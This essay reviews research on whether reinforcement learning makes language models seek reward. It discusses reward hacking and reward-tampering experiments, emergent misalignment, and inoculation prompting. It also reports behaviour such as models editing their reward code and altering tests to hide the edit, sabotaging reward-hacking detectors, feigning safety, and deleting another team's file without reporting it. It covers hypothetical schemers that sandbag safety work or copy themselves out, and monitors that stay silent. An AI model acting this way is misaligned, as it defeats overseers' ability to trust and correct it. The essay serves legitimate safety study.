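The other case involves language models that hundreds of millions of people were using. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. References to these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

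Most mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, and this was the clue. The personality, called Nerdy, had instructions to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's researchers then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher. The company wanted a playful style, and the reward happened to favor this form of it, though nobody had decided to reward goblins.

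The developers applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions.

A model that was working out what would score well had no reason to mention goblins outside the Nerdy personality, because the instructions made it clear when that personality was in use. The behavior OpenAI describes looks much more like a habit that the reward strengthened in one setting and that then appeared in others. Turner's view that reward carves habits into a network predicts this kind of result.

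Reinforcement learning may not have been the only cause. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised training, so a word that reward had made common could become more common through imitation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. The same data contained a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

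OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used these words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit their use.

The goblin references are good evidence that a reward can create a habit that persists where no reward is available. They are weaker evidence about models' goals, because favouring a word needn't involve a goal. The same model could mention goblins without considering its score and still reason carefully about the grader when it has a test to pass.

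### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether the 2022 essay had been wrong. In a second essay, published on 19 December 2025, Turner mainly argued that the cheating was specification gaming, which doesn't show that a model wants the number the tests produce. Turner made the same distinction in a comment on other researchers' work, posted under the name TurnTrout, saying that the AI is optimizing for something like passing the tests and that this is not what the 2022 essay was about.

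Turner has since withdrawn one argument from 2022, which held that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become a system's main goal, and that systems know nothing about reward that early. People seem to fit this pattern, since they come to value their friends long before they learn that their brains have a reward system. But a language model has already learned the concept of reward from its pretraining text when reinforcement learning begins. It can have thoughts about reward from the first episode, and training can strengthen them. Turner attributes the mistake to not yet understanding language models well and to picturing a robot with a button.

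This concession is bigger than it may appear, because the whole argument depends on the claim that a system working on a task isn't thinking about reward. Without that claim, Turner's account of how training works still holds, but we can no longer use it to predict whether a system will come to pursue reward. If some of the model's computations concern its grader, the same mechanism that strengthens thoughts about rubbish will strengthen those too, by an amount that has to be measured.

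Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022, for three reasons. First, models start training with a concept of reward. Second, they have read many stories in which clever AIs are obsessed with reward, so a model that comes to think of itself as a clever AI may act like them. Third, language models have proved easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably get one by asking for it or deliberately training it. The third reason makes it more likely that somebody will build such a system, but it has little bearing on whether one will appear by accident.

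Turner kept the rest of the 2022 position, including the claims that reward is not by definition a system's goal and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. Turner still expects that reinforcement learning won't produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude very rarely tampered with its reward.

The claim about definitions seems secure, and the coin agent alone is enough to establish it. The prediction is empirical, and Turner derived two testable forecasts from it.

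### The two forecasts

The first forecast is that nobody will train a reward optimizer by accident. For Turner to lose, a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major AI company or a credible replication would have to describe a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
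- It came to do so through standard training. Nobody told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of maximizing reward.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

The second forecast concerns where such behaviour would come from. It goes against Turner only if the first one does and there is also evidence that the model wasn't just imitating what it had read about badly behaved AIs. Researchers could provide that evidence by getting the same result from a model that had never read about AI, or by showing that the behaviour survives when they remove the model's stereotypes about AI. A credible analysis that traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count.

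Neither forecast appears to have failed as of December 2026, although there have been many cases of cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collected the year's cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In one, the testing organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early set of programming tasks called MirrorCode, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. That is above Turner's 70%, but it comes from one set of tasks, and nobody offered the model a choice between the reward and the work.

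The study by Højmark and colleagues comes closer, because it set what a grader rewards against what users want. But a model that gives its grader the answer the grader rewards is not interfering with the signal, so this behaviour doesn't meet the third condition. The second forecast can fail only if the first does, so it hasn't failed yet either.

It is harder to say how much credit Turner should get for this, because the third condition is stricter than the definition of a reward optimizer, which concerns only the system's choices. A system could reliably prefer reward to finished work without ever touching the machinery that records its score, and it would not count against the forecast. Turner acknowledges that reward optimization can occur without tampering and that there were no experimental data on reward optimization of that kind.

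Testing the forecast also requires an experiment in which a model must choose between finishing a task and getting a higher score. A high rate of cheating in ordinary tests isn't a substitute, because those tests don't force that choice. Until researchers run such experiments on varied tasks, the forecast could go unrefuted simply because nobody has tested it.

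## Why training could still favour a system that pursues reward

Turner argued that selecting for reward can't single out a system that wants reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris similarly observe that wanting reward would make a system behave in the way training reinforces most, but that other motives would do so about equally well. The dispute is therefore about what else could favour one motive over another.

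### A coding agent with a two-part reward

The main example is an agent that writes code. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score the reward model gives, and these determine the reward. The reward then affects how much influence the motive behind the actions will have in deployment, because the training update strengthens whatever led to a high score. That influence has its own effects, and the stock example is a large number of paperclips in the distant future. The reward is also recorded in log files, as a side effect that plays no part in training.

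In this model, a motive is anything in the system that favours actions expected to produce a certain result, even something as simple as a tendency to close every bracket. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, we find its goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal would also increase the motive's influence.

Suppose a task awards one point for each of ten tests passed, and a reward model adds up to five more. One test is faulty and accepts only a bad answer. A program that does what the user asked passes the other nine tests and gets three points from the reward model, for a total of 12. Adding an exception for the faulty test raises the total to 13, and including the confident explanations that this reward model scores highly raises it to 15. Training will favour any motive that leads to the 15-point program over a motive of simply doing what the user asked.

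Developers can remove the difference by repairing the tests and the reward model. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means changing the instructions during training to permit whatever the grader rewards. An agent that follows instructions then gets 15 too.

### Three families of motive with the same score

An agent that wants reward will write the program worth 15 if it can work out what the grader favours. So will an agent that wants something very close to reward, such as a high combined mark from the reward model and the tests.

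An agent that wants paperclips may write the same program as one that wants reward, to keep training from weakening its motives before deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an agent a *schemer*, meaning that it treats reward as a means to some other outcome that its influence would bring about. A schemer's behaviour doesn't perfectly match what training rewards, because it may see a better route to its goal. It might try to copy itself out of the company's computers or deliberately do poor work on safety research, and either could get it caught and removed. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity.

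The program worth 15 could also come from a patchwork of habits, such as one that makes failing tests pass and another that adds confident explanations. Each habit only has to correlate with reward in the situations that trigger it, and none requires a concept of reward. Researchers at Anthropic have produced a model roughly like this, which pursues reward hacks when it writes code but behaves well in chat. Turner expects training to produce something close to such a patchwork.

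Some motives lead to full reward only while the agent's options are limited. An agent that wants a high number in the log files will try to pass the tests if it can't raise the number any other way. If it finds a way to edit the log directly, it may do that instead, in which case training will no longer strengthen the motive.

These motives can be impossible to tell apart during training and still lead to very different behaviour afterwards. The reward-seeker will probably go on doing whatever a grader would reward. The schemer will try to gain lasting power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. The patchwork's behaviour depends on its particular habits, and may stay much as it was in training.

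### What could break the tie

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian reasoning, in which the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Here, the starting odds reflect how likely each motive is before we consider its score. If a patchwork starts out ten times as likely as reward-seeking and training favours both equally, the patchwork will still be ten times as likely after training.

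A single goal has the advantage of simplicity. "Get a high reward" applies to every task, and a network may need fewer parameters to store it than to store hundreds of separate habits. But "gain influence now and make paperclips later" also applies to every task, and a vast number of other long-term goals could replace making paperclips. There are therefore far more possible goals for a schemer, a system that seeks influence to serve a long-term goal, than for a reward-seeker. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined this "counting argument" for scheming at length.

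Speed favours habits over reward-seeking, because a habit is quick to apply, whereas a reward-seeker has to work out what the grader wants. A schemer also has to work out why a good score serves its distant goal. This extra reasoning doesn't change what the schemer does in training, so it may disappear, leaving a system that wants reward for its own sake instead of as a means. Redwood Research uses this argument to suggest that reward-seekers and their close relatives are more plausible than schemers.

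Nobody has measured how much each of these considerations matters, but there is better evidence about pretraining. Today's models still behave much like their pretrained versions after reinforcement learning, and many probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned more reward. Pretraining may therefore preserve the motive the developers intended, especially if the model was trained on a clear description of the behaviour they want. However, pretraining also gives the model the concept of a grader, as Turner now accepts.

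Early experience could also matter. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine the solution it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that is caught using a certain hack a few times early on and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned reward. They admit that if training often works like this, their graph won't be much help, because it treats every episode alike.

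Training might change a model's beliefs instead of its motives. An agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test may come to believe that the developers want hard-coded answers. It would behave like a reward-seeker until somebody convinced it that the developers don't want them, whereas a real reward-seeker would stop only if the reward changed.

### When thinking about the grader helps on every task

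The most common argument is that training on varied tasks could favour reward-seeking. Ajeya Cotra made this argument in 2022, Carlsmith developed it in 2023, and Turner also saw task variety as a possible route to reward-seeking. Each kind of task needs its own skills, but understanding how the training works and how graders judge can help with almost all of them. It also helps on an unfamiliar task, where the model has no habits to rely on. Cotra called acting on this understanding "playing the training game".

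A patchwork, by contrast, needs a new piece for each new kind of task. Whenever the model has no suitable habit but knows what would score well, training strengthens its reliance on that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris liken this to the way language models learn general patterns in text instead of memorizing each page. But they caution that a developer may use only a few kinds of grader, such as one reward model and a standard way of running tests, in which case a model could get top marks with one habit for each.

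*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, turns the argument into a small mathematical model. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those where the model reasons about getting reward and those where it doesn't. Then

average reward = p·R + (1 − p)·L

where p is the chance that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, R is the average reward when it does, and L is the average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls L the "local skill", because it comes from rules of thumb that may work on only one task.

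On a task with a reward of 1 or 0, the gradient of this average raises the log-odds of p at a rate of p(1 − p)(R − L), which has the same form as the update in the two-weight example. The gradient also raises the log-odds of L at a rate of (1 − p)·L(1 − L), with the factor 1 − p because only the attempts where the model isn't thinking about reward train its local skill.

Suppose the model reasons about reward on 1% of attempts (p), and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't (L). The training push is about 0.002 on p and about 0.24 on L, so L reaches 60% before p has changed much. After that, reasoning about reward no longer gives an advantage for training to reinforce.

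Now suppose there are N such tasks, and that reasoning about reward carries over completely from one task to another while local skills don't carry over at all. The push on p is then N times as large, but the push on each local skill is unchanged. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of N(R − L). If R stays at 60%, the gap R − L adds up to about 0.33 over the time L takes to catch up, so 1/p falls by about 0.33N. Since 1/p starts at 100, reward-seeking takes off with roughly 300 tasks or more. If the model had started by reasoning about reward on only 0.1% of attempts, this would take about 3,000 tasks.

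In the essay's own simulations, the rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before that reasoning prevails. The simulations show the same kind of relationship, nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting point. The result held when the tasks differed in difficulty and in how closely they resembled each other, but it required that thinking about reward help on average and carry over at least as well as local skills do.

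These are large assumptions, and nobody has yet checked them against a real training run. In the simulations, practice on attempts that don't involve thinking about reward doesn't improve the attempts that do, which the essay calls unrealistic. A reader pointed out in the later discussion that reasoning about reward takes extra computation. If that reasoning mostly relies on local skill anyway, training may do better to improve the local skill. The same reader noted that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking.

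Variety favours broad skills in general, so thinking about reward has to offer something the others don't. The obvious case is a faulty grader, because a model can't work out which wrong answer the key contains through skill at the task alone. The essay proposes an experiment that could settle some of this, in which researchers train small language models on tasks with preset values of R − L and check whether reasoning about reward spreads as the equations predict.

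Even if it does spread, the result would be reward-seeking in the broad sense, and not necessarily what Turner calls a reward optimizer.

### Systems that plan for reward by design

Some systems certainly pursue reward, because their designers defined them that way. The best known is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

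Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, review the arguments that an agent like AIXI would seek power, including power over people, to control its own reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, summarizes Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's result that reinforcement learning agents will choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets them alter what they observe, to raise the reward they observe. Hibbard compares these agents to the rats in a 1954 experiment that pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains.

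Turner concedes all this about AIXI and thinks it would kill everyone and then wirehead forever. But Turner doesn't think trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve. AIXI ranks its actions by expected reward by definition, whereas a network trained with policy gradients does so only if training happens to produce that rule.

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to close this gap in 2022 with an argument about any sufficiently advanced agent that learns from reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward.

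The agent's experience fits two explanations equally well. Its reward may be the number on the box, or it may be the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will conclude that its reward is the number the camera sees. Its best plan is then to take control of what the camera sees and prevent anyone from interfering.

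The argument depends on several assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test when the answer is worth having.
3. It doesn't consider the box explanation far more likely than the camera explanation from the start.
4. The test costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.

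Cohen doesn't think these assumptions always hold. The third probably fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that records the results of chess games. The fifth fails if the agent can't affect the outside world before its episode ends. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent for this situation and proved, given one formal assumption, that it eventually learns that meddling with the outside world won't bring it any reward.

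Developers can't easily teach the agent that its reward isn't whatever the camera sees. If they show the agent false numbers and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid, it can conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button.

Turner's objection applies mainly to the first two assumptions, which describe an agent that is already trying to find out how to get reward. Cohen replies that some valuable tasks require a system to learn what it should be doing while it works, and that networks that do well on such tasks must be doing something equivalent to forming and testing hypotheses about reward, even if nobody programmed them to. A habit may be enough for a narrow task, but an agent that keeps running to the right after somebody has moved the coin is failing to adapt. Cohen expects better training to weed out such agents much faster than evolution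 could weed out people who don't maximize their fitness.

This reply works best for agents that can observe their reward while they work, because an agent that gets no feedback can't test anything. Language models ordinarily don't see their reward. Cohen suggests that a chatbot might instead treat a phrase such as "perfect, that's great" as the sign of success and try to elicit it by any means it can. That is plausible for an assistant in a long conversation, but much less so for a system that answers one question and stops.

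### Whether a simple method can train a planner

Turner limited the 2022 argument to model-free methods such as REINFORCE. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen objects that a network trained this way may itself learn to plan for reward.

In Gwern's example, a network chooses between two levers, one of which gives more reward than the other. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the better lever, say the left one, and keeps pulling it if someone swaps the levers after training. A second network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and someone swaps the levers from time to time while REINFORCE trains it. After a later swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, with no further training.

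An example with assumed numbers shows why the network would wait before switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A pull without a reward is then four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the network initially treats the probability of a swap as 1 in 1,000, the odds are still about 4 to 1 against a swap after four consecutive failures. After five, a swap is slightly more likely than not, and the other lever becomes the better choice. REINFORCE does not include this calculation, but it can train a network to behave as though it were doing it.

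In an exchange with Gwern about planning systems, Turner says a system is optimizing for reward if most of its success comes from explicitly searching for actions that meet an explicit reward criterion, as AIXI's does. Turner doesn't count AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, because a trained network evaluates the positions its search reaches. Gwern says AlphaZero's target plainly is the reward for winning.

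They disagree partly about words. AlphaZero does plan to win, and its developers reward winning. But it has no representation of the computer that records its wins, so it could never prefer a false record to a real win.

Turner's answer doesn't really address the levers, however. Gwern's network shows that a model-free method can train a system that keeps track of where its reward comes from and acts accordingly, so we can't rule out reward-seeking just because the training method is model-free. It doesn't show that such systems are common. The network also received its rewards as an input, and the levers did nothing except provide them, so we can't tell from this example whether it would choose reward over a task. Gwern argues that language models are pushed further towards planning because they learn to imitate people, who plan. That seems right, but people plan for many things besides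 reward.

### An episode, an action or a place in deployment

The coding agent's graph has several points close to reward, and a system could want any of them. Mallen extended the model to cover these cases in a January 2026 Redwood Research essay on *fitness-seekers*, which are systems that want influence in deployment or something that directly causes it.

The usual reward-seeker wants high reward only on the current episode. How dangerous this is depends on how long the system thinks the episode lasts. If the episode is a single programming task, the system has little time to do anything drastic. If it thinks of its whole deployment as one episode, taking control from the people who score it could become the best available plan.

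A system might instead want a high return on each single action. In basic policy gradient training, the update for the action at time t depends on the return, which is the sum of the rewards from then on:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and γ is usually 1 or just under it, with values below 1 making later rewards count for less. Language models commonly get one reward at the end of the episode. If γ is 1, every action in that episode has the same return, so a system that pursues return on the action behaves exactly like one that pursues reward on the episode.

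If training scores actions separately, an agent that cares about the return on each action can behave differently from one that cares only about the reward for the finished job. Suppose an agent gets 1 for finishing a job, and an overseer adds 2 to the return of any action that asks permission before deleting a file. Asking cuts the chance of finishing from 90% to 60%. The first agent will ask, because 2.6 is more than 0.9. The second won't, because asking makes it less likely to finish. Mallen thinks that systems focused on single actions may be less likely to seize power, since that would take many actions working together. He doesn't rely on this, because a system that gained control of the reward through one action could then raise the reward for the others while giving up almost nothing.

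The third possibility is a system that wants to keep its influence in deployment and will give up reward to do so. What Mallen calls an honest test would distinguish it from a system that wants reward on the episode. In this test, developers truthfully offer a system control of its own training inside a sealed-off computer. A system that wants reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while one that wants influence will behave as the developers want. The test works only if the system believes the offer, and in practice either kind may suspect a trick.

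Whether a model pursues reward or its own continued use also matters when developers use one copy of it to monitor another. A copy that pursues its own reward has good reason to report misbehaviour, as long as the developers can recognize and reward correct reports. One that aims to stay in use might keep quiet, since a report could lead the company to withdraw the model.

Developers who find reward-seeking in a system and train against it may get a system that has stopped seeking reward, one that has learned to distrust honest tests, or one that wants influence and hides it. Once a company uses such tests to help decide which models to release, pure reward-seeking is no longer the motive that selection favours most.

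It is also unclear what a reward-seeker does when nobody is rewarding it. Suppose it is 99% sure that its training is over. If reward is its only goal, only the 1% chance that training is continuing affects its choices, so it will act as though the grader were still there. A system that also has other motives may give them more weight as it becomes surer that nobody is scoring it, which could be good or bad depending on the motives.

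The argument so far covers only motives that come from the selection of behaviour. Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, in which a system thinks about its own goals and revises them, and wrote in May 2026 that reflection might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Wanting high reward on the current episode gives a system little reason to preserve that desire for the future, whereas having a long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal. Even a weak long-term goal could therefore gradually take over in a system that has time to think.

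## Models that cheat their tests, and whether they go on to tamper with reward

The arguments so far don't establish how often a faulty grader produces a system that pursues reward. Several research groups have tried to find out by rewarding language models for cheating and then testing what else those models do. The most direct test is to give such a model a chance to change its own score.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

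Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2024 for *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They took a model trained only to be helpful and put it through a series of tasks with faulty graders. It first earned reward for agreeing with users' political views, and then for flattery in a task involving computer tools. In two further tasks, it earned reward by making a checklist of unfinished work look complete. In the final task, the model could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. The researchers used this task only for testing, so they never rewarded the model for editing the code.

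In 32,768 trials of the final task, the model edited its reward 45 times, or about once in 730 trials. In 7 of those cases, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A helpful-only model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner puts the number at 8 in 33,000, close to the count of cover-ups and well below the count of edits.

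The earlier training made a difference. If the untrained model had tampered at a rate of once in 730 trials, it would have done so about 137 times in 100,000. But a reward optimizer in Turner's sense would take the reward most of the time, and the trained model almost never did.

The rate might be low partly because the models didn't find the opportunity. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the series of tasks for OpenAI's models and let models with no extra training see their score, reflect on it and try again. On the harder checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts but cheated in 2% of the longer sessions. Among more capable models, the rate reached 97%.

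Reflection alone never led to reward tampering. When the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts from these sessions, a few cases of tampering appeared in two of three runs. In one, the model wrote that its edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". Training on single attempts produced no tampering, but this is weak evidence because two of those three runs stopped before the final test.

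Both experiments made cheating the only way to earn a high reward, so every example the models learned from was a cheat. Cheats would normally make up a much smaller share of training. Some cheats were also less deliberate than they looked. McKee-Reid and colleagues found cases where the model was trying to help by finishing the outstanding work, even though the prompt had said it was too late.

### The same reward with a different instruction

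*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes Anthropic's next experiment, which used coding tasks from the company's real training. The researchers taught models several tricks that make programming tests report success whether or not the program works. Some models learned the tricks from documents added to their training, and others from their prompts. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks where the tricks would earn full reward.

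The models learned to cheat on tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the researchers asked a model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear safe while hiding other aims. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

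A model that had simply learned to want reward would have no obvious reason to sabotage safety software when doing so doesn't improve its score. The sabotage looks more like the behaviour of a dishonest character. MacDiarmid and colleagues think pretraining had already linked cheating with other kinds of misconduct, so strengthening one also strengthened the others.

They tested this with inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to hack during training and omits that permission afterwards. The inoculated model still cheated at almost every opportunity during training, but its misbehaviour on the unrelated tests fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude.

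The grader gave the same reward for the same cheats in both versions, but a short change to the prompt, permitting the cheats, produced a model with a much better character. This is hard to explain if the reward function specifies what the trained system will want. It makes more sense if reward strengthens whatever produced the answer. Without permission, the model had to disregard what the developers evidently wanted in order to cheat, whereas with permission it could cheat by following instructions.

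*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studied the method in supervised training. One prompt asked for code that works only on the tests provided and fails on other inputs. Across four settings, such prompts reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned, without much loss of the desired skills. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training were also better at reducing how much of it the model learned.

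The update rule suggests why. Suppose a model would give a cheating answer 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time under a prompt that asks for one. In supervised training, the push on the log-odds of the supplied answer is 1 minus its current probability, which is 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.10 under the one that asks for cheating. The model therefore has much less to learn under the second prompt, and so less to carry over into other settings.

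Changing the description afterwards doesn't work as well. In another version of Anthropic's experiment, the researchers took completed attempts, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was fine, and used the results for supervised training. The model still misbehaved, especially on tests where it acted as an agent. Apparently the model needs to have permission at the time it cheats, which also fits the view that training strengthens the process that produced an answer.

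It is less certain how far the main result extends. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with openly available models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. After learning the hacks from documents, a small model called Olmo-7B tried to frame a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of general questions.

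Two of the four models also became more misaligned after reading the documents about hacking, before they had received any reward. Golechha and colleagues note that Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. So the documents caused at least part of the change in those two models' character.

### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation may hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while instructing them to be malicious. The models behaved well with an ordinary prompt, but misbehaved again when told that they were evil and, to some degree, when told that they wrote secure code.

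Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found more surprising triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on a few thousand ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten models trained with it gave Hitler as their name in at most 1% of answers in the distinctive format, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation.

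When the researchers put the training instruction back, the inoculated models' rate rose to nearly 100%, far above that of the other models. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could set off the behaviour in some of the inoculated models.

These models learned from examples that other systems or people had written, whereas Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues tested how much this matters by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the exact inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. Learning from its own answers also removed the effect of harmless prompts that resembled the training prompt.

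In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer also helped, cutting the rate under the training prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning may help because it gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, which is that the user asked for one. Anthropic's models reasoned throughout their training, which could be another reason inoculation worked better for them. But Dubiński's group used only supervised training, so we don't know how strong these hidden triggers are after reinforcement learning.

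A developer can't easily list the triggers in advance, because a prompt worded differently from the training prompt can still produce a similar internal state in the model. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that best recover a suppressed behaviour put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between these internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

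If a model has learned to cheat when cheating is allowed, how often it cheats depends largely on what it treats as permission. A prompt that mentions scores and tests might be enough. The model could therefore cheat in many evaluations without having reward as its goal.

### Training on rules against cheating

Developers could instead teach a model not to cheat before they expose it to faulty graders. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. They wrote several versions of a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Each version contained the same five rules, including one against gaming evaluations and one against helping people cause serious harm. They trained the model on documents about the rules, then on examples of following them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another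 model judged its compliance.

Next, they trained it on coding tasks that it could cheat. They measured cheating with programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. Adding questions about the constitution to about a quarter of the training, with reward for good answers, did not reduce the cheating.

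Training on the constitution still reduced cheating on short writing tasks whose prompts describe an easily exploited scoring method, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note. Even after every model had learned to cheat at coding, those trained on the constitution cheated on these writing tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

The cheating looks like a habit mostly limited to coding. A model that had learned to pursue high scores everywhere should have done so on the writing tasks too, since the prompts explained how to get them. The failure of the added constitution questions is less informative, because both a model with a patchwork of habits and a reward-seeker that gives each grader what it wants could answer those questions well and still cheat at code.

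In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models trained on the constitution to 60%, but by the end there was little difference. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models trained on the constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification.

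After training, the model evidently still treated the rules as something it had to argue its way around. Reward had strengthened the arguments that led to a harmful answer, whether or not they were good arguments. There is little sign that the model was working out what the grader would reward.

Khursheed and colleagues used one small model, and every coding task in their cheating experiment could be exploited. A larger model, or one trained on a better mixture of tasks, might follow its rules more reliably. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a rule against cheating, partly retain it in one setting, and cheat in another where cheating is rewarded.

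### How much finished models differ

Leading models cheat at very different rates, though we might expect broadly similar rates if reinforcement learning reliably made models pursue their scores. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports cheating rates for 20 models across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of its runs.

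These figures cover more than attempts to fool a grader. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also counts cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent may have been careless or too eager to finish, and it could have been either without thinking about a score. A low rate also doesn't rule out a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker behaves well when doing so earns reward.

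Differences in capability don't seem to explain the gap. AISI, the institute that repeated Anthropic's experiment, reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect training methods are responsible. Fewer than half of the models said breaking the rules was wrong when users challenged them about it.

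Rogero, by contrast, concluded that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Both findings can be true, because the first is about how often models cheat rather than how sophisticated their cheating is.

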